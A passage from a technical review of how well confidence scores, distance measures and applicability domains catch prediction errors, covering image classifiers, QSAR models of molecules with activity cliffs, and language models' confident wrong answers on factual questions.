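On CIFAR-10 the fault is large enough to change which method looks better. With the standard 32-bit numbers, 82% of the vision transformer's top probabilities rounded to 1, and softmax confidence had an AURC of 3.48. With 64-bit numbers its AURC was 0.95. The Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 1.48, so it would have looked better than softmax confidence at 32 bits, although it is worse. The convolutional network was less confident, and only 1.5% of its probabilities rounded to 1. Dividing all the logits by a constant before applying the softmax also reduces the problem. Jaeger and colleagues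 warn that the fault affects any study that used softmax confidence from a vision transformer as its baseline.

### The same detectors under a different scoring rule

Another 2022 comparison, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues), also favoured the old method. It tested nine scores on 45 ImageNet classifiers. Four of the eight test sets contained new classes, and the other four contained ordinary, corrupted or stylized images from the familiar classes. The study counted it as a mistake when a detector rejected a correct prediction or accepted a wrong one.

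No method consistently beat softmax confidence by much. On the VGG19 network, with a threshold that accepted 99% of the correctly classified training images, softmax confidence made mistakes on 31.8% of test images, while ViM, a newer score that combines features and logits, made mistakes on 68.3%. On another network, Swin-B, ViM was the best method, but it beat softmax confidence by only 0.14 percentage points. Like Guérin and colleagues' recall, these averages depend on the mix of images, because the network is wrong about every image in half of the test sets.

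The way detectors are scored can by itself change which one performs best. Detectors are commonly compared by the share of unusual images they wrongly accept when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ones. On a ResNet-50, this share was 27.5 percentage points higher for softmax confidence than for GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients. When Zhu, Chen and colleagues removed misclassified photographs from the ordinary set, the share was 16.6 points lower for softmax confidence than for GradNorm. Softmax confidence had done worse with those photographs included because it gave them low scores.

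In *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024) found the same effect when they compared four newer detectors on CIFAR-10. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the correctly classified photographs, the detectors also accepted 11% to 37% of the unusual images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the misclassified photographs, they accepted 39% to 85% of the unusual images. Many misclassified photographs evidently have scores close to those of unusual images. This overlap is a failure on a benchmark for unusual inputs, but a detector meant to catch errors should reject those photographs.

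Detectors of unusual inputs provide some information about errors on ordinary inputs, but Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that softmax confidence provides more. They measured how well each score ranked right answers above wrong ones on ordinary test images. For a ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.85. Four detectors applied to the same trained network, without changing its predictions, had AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.78. The results were similar for two other networks and on ImageNet.

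Training a network to detect unusual inputs better did not help it detect errors either. One such method, LogitNorm, lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.85 to 0.80. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to such methods making networks less confident in their correct answers, so that confidence differs less between right and wrong answers.

They found a similar problem with training methods meant to improve calibration. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well, reduced the expected calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 0.150 to 0.057, but the AUROC for detecting errors stayed at about 0.85. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty, lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.90 to 0.81, so a guard that only accepts or rejects predictions would have worked better without label smoothing.

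A detector can get worse because its classifier gets better. LeVine and colleagues designed a detector that learns from the classifier's mistakes during training, using them as a substitute for unusual inputs. On MNIST, after three passes through the training data, the classifier labeled 88% of the training digits correctly, and the detector separated digits from photographs of textures with an AUROC of 0.96. After eight passes, the classifier's accuracy rose to 98%, but the detector's AUROC fell to 0.08. It now usually rated the textures as more ordinary than the digits, apparently because the classifier made too few mistakes for the detector to learn from.

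### Accuracy after rejecting distant images

Distance can still help catch errors. In 2021, Ji and colleagues tested a local error bound that combines nearby training errors with a penalty for sparse data. Their two CIFAR-100 networks correctly classified about 70% to 73% of ordinary test images. Rejecting the images with the worst bounds raised accuracy on the rest to between 90% and 92%, averaged over thresholds. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from about 92% to between 98% and 99%.

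The average includes strict thresholds, at which the guard accepts few images, so someone who wants to keep most predictions would gain less than 20 percentage points. Softmax entropy gave almost the same improvement, consistent with its similar AUROC for detecting errors. The bound was better than entropy at detecting unusual inputs. Its AUROC on that task was on average 0.007 below that of the best method in each setting, while entropy's was 0.025 below.

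How well a distance score detects errors also depends on how distance is measured. In the same experiments, a score based on the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class had an AUROC for detecting errors of 0.67 on one CIFAR-10 network and 0.47 on the other. A score based on distance to the nearest cluster of training images had AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.87.

Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, used a separate network to compute embeddings of the ImageNet training images. Their method, Embedding Density, accepts a prediction only if enough of these images lie within a set distance of the new image. They tested six classifiers on ImageNet-V2, a later collection made to resemble the original test set, and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. They chose the distance and the required number of nearby images using a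 separate part of ImageNet-V2.

To summarize the benefit, they took the average rise in accuracy as coverage fell from 100% to 10% and divided it by the largest possible rise. A value of 1 would mean that every accepted prediction was right. For the classifier DeiT-Base, the value on ImageNet-V2 was 0.45. DeiT-Base classified about 70% of all the images correctly, so this value corresponds to an average accuracy of roughly 83% (0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30). On ObjectNet, where it was right only 27% of the time, the value was 0.21 and the average accuracy about 42%. The ObjectNet value varied a lot between groups of classes (standard deviation 0.15).

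Kazanskii and Kasianov also tested whether nearest-neighbour distance could distinguish images in ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet from those in the original ImageNet. The AUROC was 0.59 for ImageNet-V2, not far above chance, and 0.85 for ObjectNet. Yet distance predicted errors better on ImageNet-V2 than on ObjectNet. This is strong evidence that detecting unusual inputs and detecting errors are different tasks, although the classifiers' low accuracy on ObjectNet may explain part of this result.

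The benefit came largely from the choice of embeddings. The best came from DINO-V2, a network trained on 142 million images. With embeddings from the much smaller MobileNet-V2, the value for DeiT-Base on ImageNet-V2 fell from 0.45 to 0.19. The accuracy curves show that the classifier is more often correct on images closer to its training images. They have no softmax baseline, so they don't show that distance detects errors the classifier's own confidence would miss.

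### Limits of what a classifier's features reveal

In 2025, Li and colleagues argued that the usual detectors fail even at recognising unusual inputs, because they measure the wrong thing. Distance scores measure whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, while softmax scores measure whether the prediction is uncertain among the known classes. Both can miss an image from a new class, because its features may be familiar, like those of the dogs that a network embedded among the cats, and its prediction may be confident.

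Li and colleagues estimated the best result any distance score could achieve. They trained a linear classifier on the features of ImageNet photographs and of images from other classes. This gave it examples of the unusual images it had to find, which real detectors do not have. Even with features from the largest network they tested, a version of DINO-V2, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of new classes was more than 0.05 below the perfect score of 1. They call this shortfall irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it. All the existing detectors they tested did worse than the linear classifier.

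Softmax confidence often failed to detect unusual images. A threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images also accepted more than 60% of the unusual ones, averaged over 14 networks and several confidence scores. The scores were no better than chance at distinguishing photographs of striped textures from ordinary images.

The opposite mistake occurred with ordinary photographs that show several objects. Networks were less confident about these, and the AUROC for separating them from images of new classes was only about 0.6. Li and colleagues count this as a failure because the photographs come from ImageNet. But if a photograph shows a desk and a keyboard and only one label counts as correct, low confidence is reasonable, and a system meant to catch errors might be right to reject the photograph.

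They also tested common remedies. One is to train the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of outside images. This improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than ten percentage points. Another is to add a class for everything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups or skyscrapers.

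Measuring uncertainty about the network's parameters, for example by checking whether separately trained networks disagree, has a different weakness. This uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, even though unusual inputs are no less common. In a test with three classes, detection of unusual inputs got worse as Li and colleagues added ordinary training data.

A detector can also model the density of the training images directly, but a more accurate density model is not always a better detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unusual inputs follow one centred on 2. A density model centred on 0 fits the ordinary inputs perfectly and separates the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving the model far to the left makes it fit the ordinary inputs very poorly but raises the AUROC to about 0.92, because larger numbers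 then count as more unusual.

These experiments use new classes, so they do not test whether distance predicts errors on ordinary images. They do weaken the argument that a guard needs only a good detector of unusual inputs, because such detectors do not reliably identify even those inputs.

### Subgroups within the test set

Selective classification, which accepts only predictions with high enough confidence, can catch errors well on average and still lower accuracy for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Rejecting more predictions raised average accuracy but often widened the gaps between groups, and accuracy fell for some groups. In Waterbirds, one of the datasets, most waterbirds in the training images appear in front of water, and this spurious correlation often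 leads networks to misclassify the ones on land.

Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. A guard with threshold τ accepts predictions with margins above τ or below −τ. If a group's margins follow a bell curve, raising the threshold improves accuracy on the group's accepted predictions if the group's accuracy was above 50% without the guard, and reduces it if that accuracy was below 50%.

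In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, 900 belong to a main group whose margins centre on 1.5, and 100 belong to a small group whose margins centre on −0.25. The margins in each group have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the effect of a threshold of 1.

| | Accuracy with every prediction accepted | Share accepted | Accuracy among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 93% | 70% | 99% |
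| Small group | 40% | 33% | 32% |
| All photographs | 88% | 66% | 96% |

With the guard, the small group's accuracy falls from 40% to 32% and the group accounts for about 80% of the accepted errors, even though the guard succeeds by the measure in the last row. The group's members may lie well inside the training region, as the waterbirds on land do if the similarity score depends mainly on the bird.

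Jones and colleagues also trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before any rejection. For these models, rejecting uncertain predictions improved accuracy in all groups. But the method works only if someone has identified the groups in the training data, so it cannot protect a group that nobody has noticed.

FD-Shifts tests a related case, in which the subgroup is missing from the training data. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the AURC of softmax confidence rose from 14.2 on ordinary images to 70.0 on new subclasses, partly because the classifier was less accurate. The confidence score that works best on ordinary test images can also be much the worse choice on unusual ones. On CAMELYON, a collection of tissue images, averaging the softmax output over runs with randomly disabled units lowered the AURC from 0.09 to 0.05 on ordinary test images, but raised it from 62.5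 to 304 on tissue from a hospital that was missing from the training data.

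## Molecules: prediction error measured against distance from the training set

Drug developers use models to predict what a molecule will do before anyone makes or tests it. One kind, the quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model, uses a molecule's structure to predict how strongly it will act on a particular protein or whether it will be toxic. Chemists have long expected developers to state a model's applicability domain, the range of molecules for which its predictions should be reliable. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes this one of its five principles for validating QSAR models. *Study of the Applicability Domain of the QSAR Classification Models* (Luque Ruiz and Gómez-Nieto, 2018) lists the other four as a defined quantity to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, suitable measures of fit and predictive power, and a mechanistic explanation where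 possible.

Most methods define the domain as the region close to the training molecules, so papers in this field often report errors separately for near and distant molecules.

### Tanimoto similarity

To compare molecules, chemists usually turn each one into a fingerprint, a list of ones and zeros that describes its parts. Rybka, Danel and Podlewska (2025), in *PROFIS*, distinguish two kinds. In a key-based fingerprint, each position stands for a substructure chosen in advance, with a 1 if the molecule contains it. A circular fingerprint encodes the surroundings of each atom, and its positions have no fixed meaning. Here is a key-based fingerprint with only six positions, made up for illustration:

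| Substructure | Aspirin | Salicylic acid |
|---|---|---|
| Benzene ring | 1 | 1 |
| Carboxylic acid | 1 | 1 |
| Ester | 1 | 0 |
| Methyl group | 1 | 0 |
| Hydroxyl group on the ring | 0 | 1 |
| Chlorine atom | 0 | 0 |

The Tanimoto similarity is the number of substructures that both molecules contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains:

T = c / (a + b − c)

Aspirin has a = 4 of the substructures, salicylic acid has b = 3, and they share c = 2, so T = 2/5 = 0.4. The Tanimoto distance is 1 − T, or 0.6. The missing chlorine atom has no effect, because the formula ignores substructures that both molecules lack.

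Different molecules can have a similarity of 1. For example, moving the hydroxyl group of salicylic acid to the position opposite the carboxyl group gives 4-hydroxybenzoic acid, which has the same six-position fingerprint. Real fingerprints often have a thousand or more positions and miss fewer such differences, but they still leave out some of the structure.

### Average error rises with distance

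Thrombin is an enzyme that makes blood clot, and several anticoagulant drugs work by blocking it. Kaya and Emre (2026), in *An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity*, trained models on 4,151 compounds to predict how strongly a compound blocks thrombin. They measured potency on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a tenfold difference in the concentration needed. The 1,038 test compounds shared no scaffold (the core framework of a molecule) with the training compounds. The measure of accuracy was

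R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

where y is the measured potency, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average potency. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average.

Kaya and Emre divided the test compounds into four equal groups by their similarity to the nearest training compound. R² was 0.26, 0.49, 0.73 and 0.75, from the least to the most similar group. They also set an applicability domain with a maximum Tanimoto distance of 0.587, which is the average nearest-neighbour distance within the training set plus three standard deviations. R² was only 0.60 for the 962 compounds inside the domain and about zero (−0.004) for the 76 outside it.

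These figures make the boundary look sharper than it is, because R² also depends on how much potency varies within a group, and potency varied less among the compounds outside the domain. The root-mean-square error was 0.95 for the whole test set and 0.93 inside the domain, which implies about 1.19 outside. In concentration terms, a typical error grows from a factor of about 8 inside the domain to about 15 outside. If potency had varied as much outside the domain as inside, the same errors would have given an R² of about 0.35 for the outside compounds.

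By the same arithmetic, compounds inside the domain account for almost nine-tenths of the total squared error. Rejecting every compound outside the domain would remove the worst group of predictions but leave most of the error.

Some of the remaining error comes from the measurements. Among 627 sets of repeated measurements of the same compound, Kaya and Emre found 96 in which the results differed by more than a factor of ten. They discarded those sets, but they could not check another 4,843 values this way because each came from a single measurement.

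A classifier that predicts whether compounds block hERG was also more accurate on compounds similar to its training data. hERG is a potassium channel in the heart, and blocking it is a common drug safety problem because it can cause dangerous heart rhythms. Ogura, Sato and colleagues (2019), in *Support Vector Machine model for hERG inhibitory activities*, tested their classifier on 87,361 compounds and counted those with a similarity below 0.6 to every training compound as outside the domain. They measured accuracy with kappa, the agreement between predicted and true classes beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.76 inside the domain and 0.51 for the 12,519 compounds outside it.

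Distance mainly made the classifier miss more of the compounds that block hERG. It found only 39% of them outside the domain, compared with 67% in the whole test set, but it recognised non-blockers equally well in both. A prediction that a distant compound is a non-blocker is therefore less trustworthy than the overall accuracy of 98.4% suggests. That accuracy is a poor guide to safety anyway, because only 3.4% of the test compounds block hERG, so calling every compound a non-blocker would be right 96.6% of the time.

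### Groups of predictions and single predictions

These results all concern groups of compounds. Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024) point out in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* that accuracy follows a domain measure only on average, and a prediction well inside the domain can have a larger error than one near its edge.

One study compared several measures on data about house prices, energy use in buildings, abalone and wine. For each measure, it found the highest coverage at which the average error stayed below a threshold. Disagreement among copies of a model trained on resampled data had the highest average coverage, at 62%, compared with 48% for the best distance measure. However, a distance measure did better on both sets of house prices.

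Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, show how much harder single predictions are to judge than groups. Their method estimates the density K of the training data by placing a small bump on each training example and adding the bumps together. The dissimilarity of an input x is

d(x) = 1 − K(x) / K_max

where K_max is the highest density at any training example. It is 0 where the training data are most crowded and 1 where no training example is near enough to contribute. The method then learns a cut-off for d from examples that the model did not train on. A single prediction counts as acceptable if its error is smaller than the average error from always predicting the mean.

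Schultz and colleagues tested four types of model on four sets of materials data and one artificial dataset. When they grouped test cases by d, the learned cut-off perfectly separated groups with acceptable errors from the others in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. They note that this is partly because they chose the cut-off to fit the same groups. The results for single predictions varied much more. With a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on the diffusion data, 57% of predictions were acceptable. The cut-off kept most of these, and 96% of the predictions it kept were acceptable. With the same kind of model on superconductors, 62% were acceptable with or without the cut-off, because it rejected almost nothing.

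The models' uncertainty estimates also tended to get worse with distance. For random forests, a cut-off on d separated groups with useful uncertainty estimates from groups without them on all five datasets, but it often failed for other models. Distance can therefore help identify where a model's confidence is useful. But Schultz and colleagues deliberately tested on data increasingly unlike the training data, so their results are better evidence about distant inputs than about errors where training data are dense.

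### Activity cliffs

Chemists call a large difference in activity between two similar molecules an activity cliff. *Benchmarking compound activity prediction for real-world drug discovery applications* gives the usual criterion as a difference of at least ten or a hundred times. *Investigating Graph Neural Networks and Classical Feature-Extraction Techniques* (2024) explains that a small change in structure can alter a molecule's three-dimensional shape, or how or where it binds to the protein. The distance bound assumes smoothness, and that assumption fails at an activity cliff, however close the nearest training molecule is.

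Whether a pair counts as a cliff depends partly on how similarity is measured. If salicylic acid and 4-hydroxybenzoic acid differed in activity, the six-position fingerprint above would make them look like one molecule with two conflicting measurements. A more detailed fingerprint would show them as two similar molecules that form a cliff, and another might place them too far apart to count as one. *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* (2026) describes all three outcomes and concludes that closeness is a property of the metric rather than of the pair of molecules.

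Models make larger errors at activity cliffs. *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* compared 720 models and found that every method tended to perform poorly on them. The size of the training set did not explain the error on cliff molecules. A Valence Labs summary of the paper adds that with more than about 1,000 to 1,500 molecules, a model's overall error is a good predictor of its error at cliffs, but developers should still expect performance to drop substantially there.

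### A test set built from cliffs

In May 2026, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Molecular Similarity Works*, introduced CliffSplit, a way of dividing a dataset so that cliffs run between the training and test molecules. A random split often leaves both molecules of a cliff in the training set, where they cannot reveal an error. CliffSplit begins by giving pairs of molecules a score:

C = s^α · r^β

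Here, s is the Tanimoto similarity of the two molecules and r ranks their difference in the predicted property, from 0 for the smallest difference to 1 for the largest. The exponents α and β set the weight of each factor. The highest-scoring pairs count as cliffs, but only a limited number can involve the same molecule.

CliffSplit then assigns molecules to the training and test sets so that no cliff has both of its molecules in the test set and as many cliffs as possible have one molecule in each. For these divided cliffs, a model has to predict one molecule's value after learning a very different value for its partner. The test molecules are then sorted into four groups by their worst cliff with a training molecule, measured as similarity multiplied by the difference in the property.

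Hu and colleagues trained five neural networks on six properties. Three come from QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small molecules with properties computed from quantum mechanics. The others come from three much smaller collections of measured properties. For each network, they divided the average error in the group with the worst cliffs by the average error in the group with the mildest. The table shows the range of this ratio across the five networks, and the range of average similarity across four levels of cliff severity.

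| Property | Error ratio, worst to mildest | Average similarity of cliff pairs |
|---|---|---|
| QM9, highest occupied orbital energy | 1.24–2.60 | 0.04–0.11 |
| QM9, lowest unoccupied orbital energy | 1.26–1.82 | 0.04–0.11 |
| QM9, gap between the two | 1.15–1.35 | 0.04–0.11 |
| Lipophilicity (preference for fat over water) | 1.37–1.79 | 0.66–0.78 |
| ESOL (solubility in water) | 1.07–1.39 | 0.62–0.92 |
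| FreeSolv (energy of dissolving in water) | 0.72–1.25 | 0.58–0.62 |

The largest ratio, 2.60, is for the network GotenNet, whose average error on the highest occupied orbital rose from 11 to 29 thousandths of an electronvolt. This ratio is an outlier, since 12 of the 15 ratios on QM9 are below 1.4.

The last column shows a more serious problem with the QM9 results. Two molecules with a similarity of 0.1 share only a tenth of their combined substructures, far fewer than aspirin and salicylic acid share in the earlier example. Few chemists would call such a pair an activity cliff. The test molecules did have closer relatives in the training set, with a median nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.57 to 0.59, but these were mostly not the molecules they were paired with in the supposed cliffs. When paired molecules have so little in common, the score depends mostly on the difference in the property.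 The worst group may then consist mainly of molecules with extreme values, which models often predict badly for other reasons.

The QM9 split also separates only 6% to 8% of the cliff pairs, putting one molecule in the training set and the other in the test set. A random split in the same proportions would separate about 16%. In the three small datasets, 54% to 59% of the cliff pairs are separated, and the paired molecules are much more alike. These datasets therefore give cleaner evidence about cliffs, though from far fewer molecules.

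The effect is clearest on Lipophilicity, where all five networks made their largest errors in the group with the worst cliffs. The error of one network, Uni-Mol, rose from 0.34 to 0.61 logarithmic units. On ESOL the ratios were all above 1, but every network did worst in the third group rather than the fourth. FreeSolv mostly does not show the effect, because three of the five networks had smaller errors in the worst group than in the mildest. The diagnostics for ESOL, FreeSolv and Lipophilicity are based on only 41, 19 and 127 cliff pairs, respectively, and the paper gives two different sizes for each of these test sets.

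Hu and colleagues also measured how error varied with similarity to the nearest training molecule on the small datasets. The rank correlation ranged from −0.35 to +0.05, and 14 of the 15 values were negative. Molecules closer to the training data tended to have smaller errors, as in the thrombin study, but the relation was weak. On Lipophilicity, the largest of the three datasets, the correlation was between −0.10 and −0.01. Cliff severity was only slightly more strongly correlated with error there, at 0.11 to 0.19. The split may weaken the relation with similarity because it favours test molecules that have a similar but misleading partner in the training set.

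Some of the error at cliffs seems avoidable. Hu and colleagues retrained the networks with CliffLoss, which gives more weight to errors on cliff molecules. On Lipophilicity, Uni-Mol's ratio fell from 1.78 to 1.25 and its overall error fell by 9.7%. The molecular structures evidently contained information about the cliffs that ordinary training had not fully used.

### Whether uncertainty rises at cliffs

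CliffSplit measures error but not uncertainty, which Hu and colleagues leave to future work. A large error at a cliff would do less harm if the model also reported high uncertainty there. Whether the model does so probably depends on which side of the cliff the training data cover.

Suppose a new molecule has a true potency of 5.0, but the three nearest training molecules have potencies of 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1. Nothing in those three values suggests a cliff. If a fourth neighbour has a potency of 5.2, the standard deviation of the neighbours' potencies rises from 0.1 to 1.4. The cliff is then visible in the training data, though it may still be unclear which side of it the new molecule is on.

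*A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) sorts the main ways of estimating uncertainty into four families. Distance-based methods ignore the property values of neighbouring molecules, so they cannot react to a cliff, where similar molecules have very different values. Ensembles measure disagreement among several models, so they should react only if the models treat the conflicting neighbours differently. In mean-variance estimation, a network predicts both the property and the size of its own error, so it could learn that errors are large in regions where the training data contains cliffs. Union-based methods train a second model, such as a random forest, on the features of the first, and their behaviour at a cliff depends on that second model.

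Some older methods use the values or errors of nearby training molecules. *DPRESS* (Clark, 2009) estimates the uncertainty of a prediction from the model's error on the nearest training compound, adjusted for distance. It flags a prediction as uncertain only if the model already fits that compound poorly. *Evaluating High-Variance Leaves as Uncertainty Measure for Random Forest Regression* notes that well-covered parts of chemical space can still be hard to model. Each tree in a random forest sorts the training molecules into small groups, called leaves, and the paper tests whether widely differing values within a leaf indicate an unreliable prediction.

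Luque Ruiz and Gómez-Nieto's rivality index compares a molecule's distances to its own class and to the other class, much as the Trust Score does. In one of their datasets, one molecule had 23 neighbours of the other class that were closer than any member of its own. Both algorithms they tested misclassified it, and the index flagged it as a cliff. But the index used the molecule's true class. Without that information, the 23 neighbours would have looked like unanimous evidence for the wrong class.

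Few studies directly measure uncertainty at activity cliffs. *TerraBind* (2026), which predicts how strongly molecules bind to proteins, names these cliffs as one reason error is especially hard to estimate. Its predictions with lower uncertainty were more often within a factor of ten of the true value, both on a public benchmark and on company data. That result is an average, so the uncertainty could still be too low at cliffs. *MUBen* (2023) mentions finding activity cliffs as a use for calibrated uncertainty, but warns that large models can overfit the fine-tuning data and become overconfident.

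*Similarity-based pairing improves efficiency of siamese neural networks for regression tasks* reports the most suggestive result, using the same three small collections as Hu and colleagues. On FreeSolv, removing the 20% of compounds with the highest uncertainty lowered the root-mean-square error from 1.1 to 0.7. Uncertainty also tended to be lower for compounds with more similar reference molecules. When fewer than 10% of the compounds remained, however, the error fluctuated instead of continuing to fall. The paper suggests that statistical noise caused this, possibly made worse by activity cliffs. With so few compounds left, noise alone could explain the fluctuation, but confident errors at cliffs would produce the same pattern.

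Another approach is to predict where cliffs will occur. *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (Cuccarese, 2026) built a model from 25 million pairs of molecules that differ by one small modification. The model ranked the position where a change was most likely to cause a cliff first 53% of the time, compared with 27% for a random ranking. Predicting which modification to make at that position was much harder. The rank correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.27, and it fell to −0.31 on new scaffolds. A guard based on this model could warn that part of a molecule is sensitive to change, but it could not reliably identify which altered molecules would behave differently.

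## Language models: confident errors on familiar subjects

Chemists can calculate how close a new molecule is to every molecule in a training set. When a language model's training text is unpublished, researchers use the fame of a subject as a proxy for how closely a question resembles that text. On average, models answer questions about well-known subjects correctly more often. But they can also be more confident in a wrong answer when it often appears alongside the subject, as in Wang and colleagues' test with SimpleQA.

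### Famous names in wrong answers

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked language models who directed a film (10,964 questions), who performed a song (2,157) and in which city a basketball player was born (13,309). They tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and five open-weight models from 2024 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They measured a model's confidence as the average probability of the tokens in its answer. They measured the fame of a film, person or city by how many languages have a Wikipedia page about it, and how closely a subject and an answer are linked by how many Wikipedia articles mention both.

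Every model's average confidence was higher than its accuracy on every set of questions. GPT-3.5 answered 94% of the film questions correctly with an average confidence of 0.99, but only 35% of the birthplace questions with an average confidence of 0.79. Qwen2.5-32B answered 8% of the birthplace questions correctly with an average confidence of 0.80.

Ni and colleagues report that wrong answers tend to be better known than the right ones. For the five open-weight models, the wrong answer was more famous in 48% to 64% of the errors about films, 44% to 60% of those about songs and 69% to 79% of those about birthplaces. The film and song ranges are weaker evidence than they seem, because a wrong director picked at random from the same list would be more famous than the right one about half the time. The wrong directors GPT-3.5 named were much less famous than the right ones, with a median of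 5 Wikipedia languages against 21.

The tendency towards famous names is clear only for birthplaces, where GPT-3.5's wrong answers had a median of 186 languages and the right answers 75. Its 8,667 wrong answers named only about 1,150 different cities. When a model hasn't learned where a player was born, it seems to name a large city instead.

The open-weight models' wrong answers were usually no more closely linked to the subject than the right answers. The wrong answer shared more Wikipedia articles with the subject than the right answer did in only 5% to 16% of errors about films and songs, and in 33% to 47% of errors about birthplaces.

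### Confidence in the wrong answers

To test whether fame raises confidence, Ni and colleagues ranked the answers on each measure, subtracted the part of each ranking that the other measures could predict, and correlated what was left. The table shows the resulting partial correlations with confidence among wrong answers only. The basketball results leave out the three Qwen2.5 models because they got too few birthplaces right.

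| Questions | Models | Articles shared by subject and answer | Fame of the answer | Fame of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Five open-weight | 0.18 to 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.31 | about 0.05 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Songs | Five open-weight | 0.14 to 0.46 | 0.01 to 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| Songs | GPT-3.5 | 0.66 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Basketball | Two open-weight | −0.10 and −0.02 | −0.02 and 0.10 | 0.16 and 0.17 |
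| Basketball | GPT-3.5 | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.16 |

For films and songs, every model was more confident in wrong answers that shared more articles with the subject. The effect disappeared for basketball. Ni and colleagues suggest that this is because players and cities share too few articles for the differences to matter. The median was one shared article for GPT-3.5's wrong answers and three for its right ones. The answer's fame had a consistent effect only for the open-weight models on films. Larger models did not show weaker correlations. For the three sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation with shared articles on films was 0.20, 0.22 and 0.23.

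The last column, which concerns the fame of the subject in the question, is this study's closest measure of confident errors near the training data. Models were somewhat more confident in wrong birthplaces when the player was famous, but the correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation, and the correlation was weaker for films and songs. The stronger correlations all involve the answer, which a guard cannot inspect until the model has given it. These correlations do not show that fame causes the confidence.

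Ni and colleagues then used fame to correct the confidence. They trained a small network on half of the questions to predict whether an answer was right, given its token probability and the three Wikipedia measures, and tested it on the other half. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254.

Isotonic regression achieved 90% of that reduction using the token probabilities without the Wikipedia measures, lowering the average to 0.305. This standard method replaces each confidence value with the accuracy observed around that value. For basketball, the Wikipedia measures lowered the figure only from 0.388 to 0.382.

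Wikipedia data helped more with ranking, which isotonic regression leaves almost unchanged. Adding the number of Wikipedia articles shared by the subject and the answer raised the average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88. This count can help even though it raises confidence in some wrong answers, because right answers usually share many more articles with their subjects. For Llama 3 8B on films, the median was 11 for right answers and zero for wrong ones. A confident answer that shares no articles with its subject is therefore suspect. When Ni and colleagues had the models estimate the three measures themselves, average confidence in wrong answers was 0.314, no better than with isotonic regression.

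### Errors on questions a model can answer

If a fact is famous, a model has probably learned it, but this isn't certain. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model had already shown it could answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, repeated the work with more prompts. Both studies used open-weight models from 2024, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and short factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

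To establish that a model knows an answer, researchers ask it the question six times. The model gives its most probable answer once and answers with some randomness five times, each time after seeing three example questions. It counts as knowing the answer if all six replies match the reference answer. Llama-3.1-8B passed this test on 66% of the TriviaQA questions and gave six wrong replies on 31%, so about 3% of the questions got a mix of right and wrong replies.

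They then ask the known questions again after a different introduction and a single example. In one introduction, the user writes like a child who needs help with a school project. Another, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test. *HACK* adds introductions that few people would consider tricky, such as an instruction to be truthful. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the first test, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

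Across three models and four kinds of introduction, error rates on the known questions ranged from 4% to 14%. When instructed to be truthful, the models still got 4% to 12% wrong.

In terms of the distance bound, these errors come from the model's sensitivity to its input (a large L_f). The question is the same, so its true answer doesn't change, and the model had answered it correctly six times, so the local fit was perfect. A guard that relied on the model's record on that exact question would have accepted the wrong answer. A similarity score might reflect the new introduction, depending on how heavily its embedding weights the question itself.

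Both studies measured the model's confidence in these errors with three signals: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. For each signal, the studies set the confidence threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of each. In *HACK*, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions counted as confident, depending on the model, signal and dataset.

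The term "high certainty" overstates the model's confidence in some of these errors. In one test with Mistral-7B, the threshold was a probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of the errors exceeded it. The instruction-tuned version was more confident, with about 20% of its errors at 0.9 or above.

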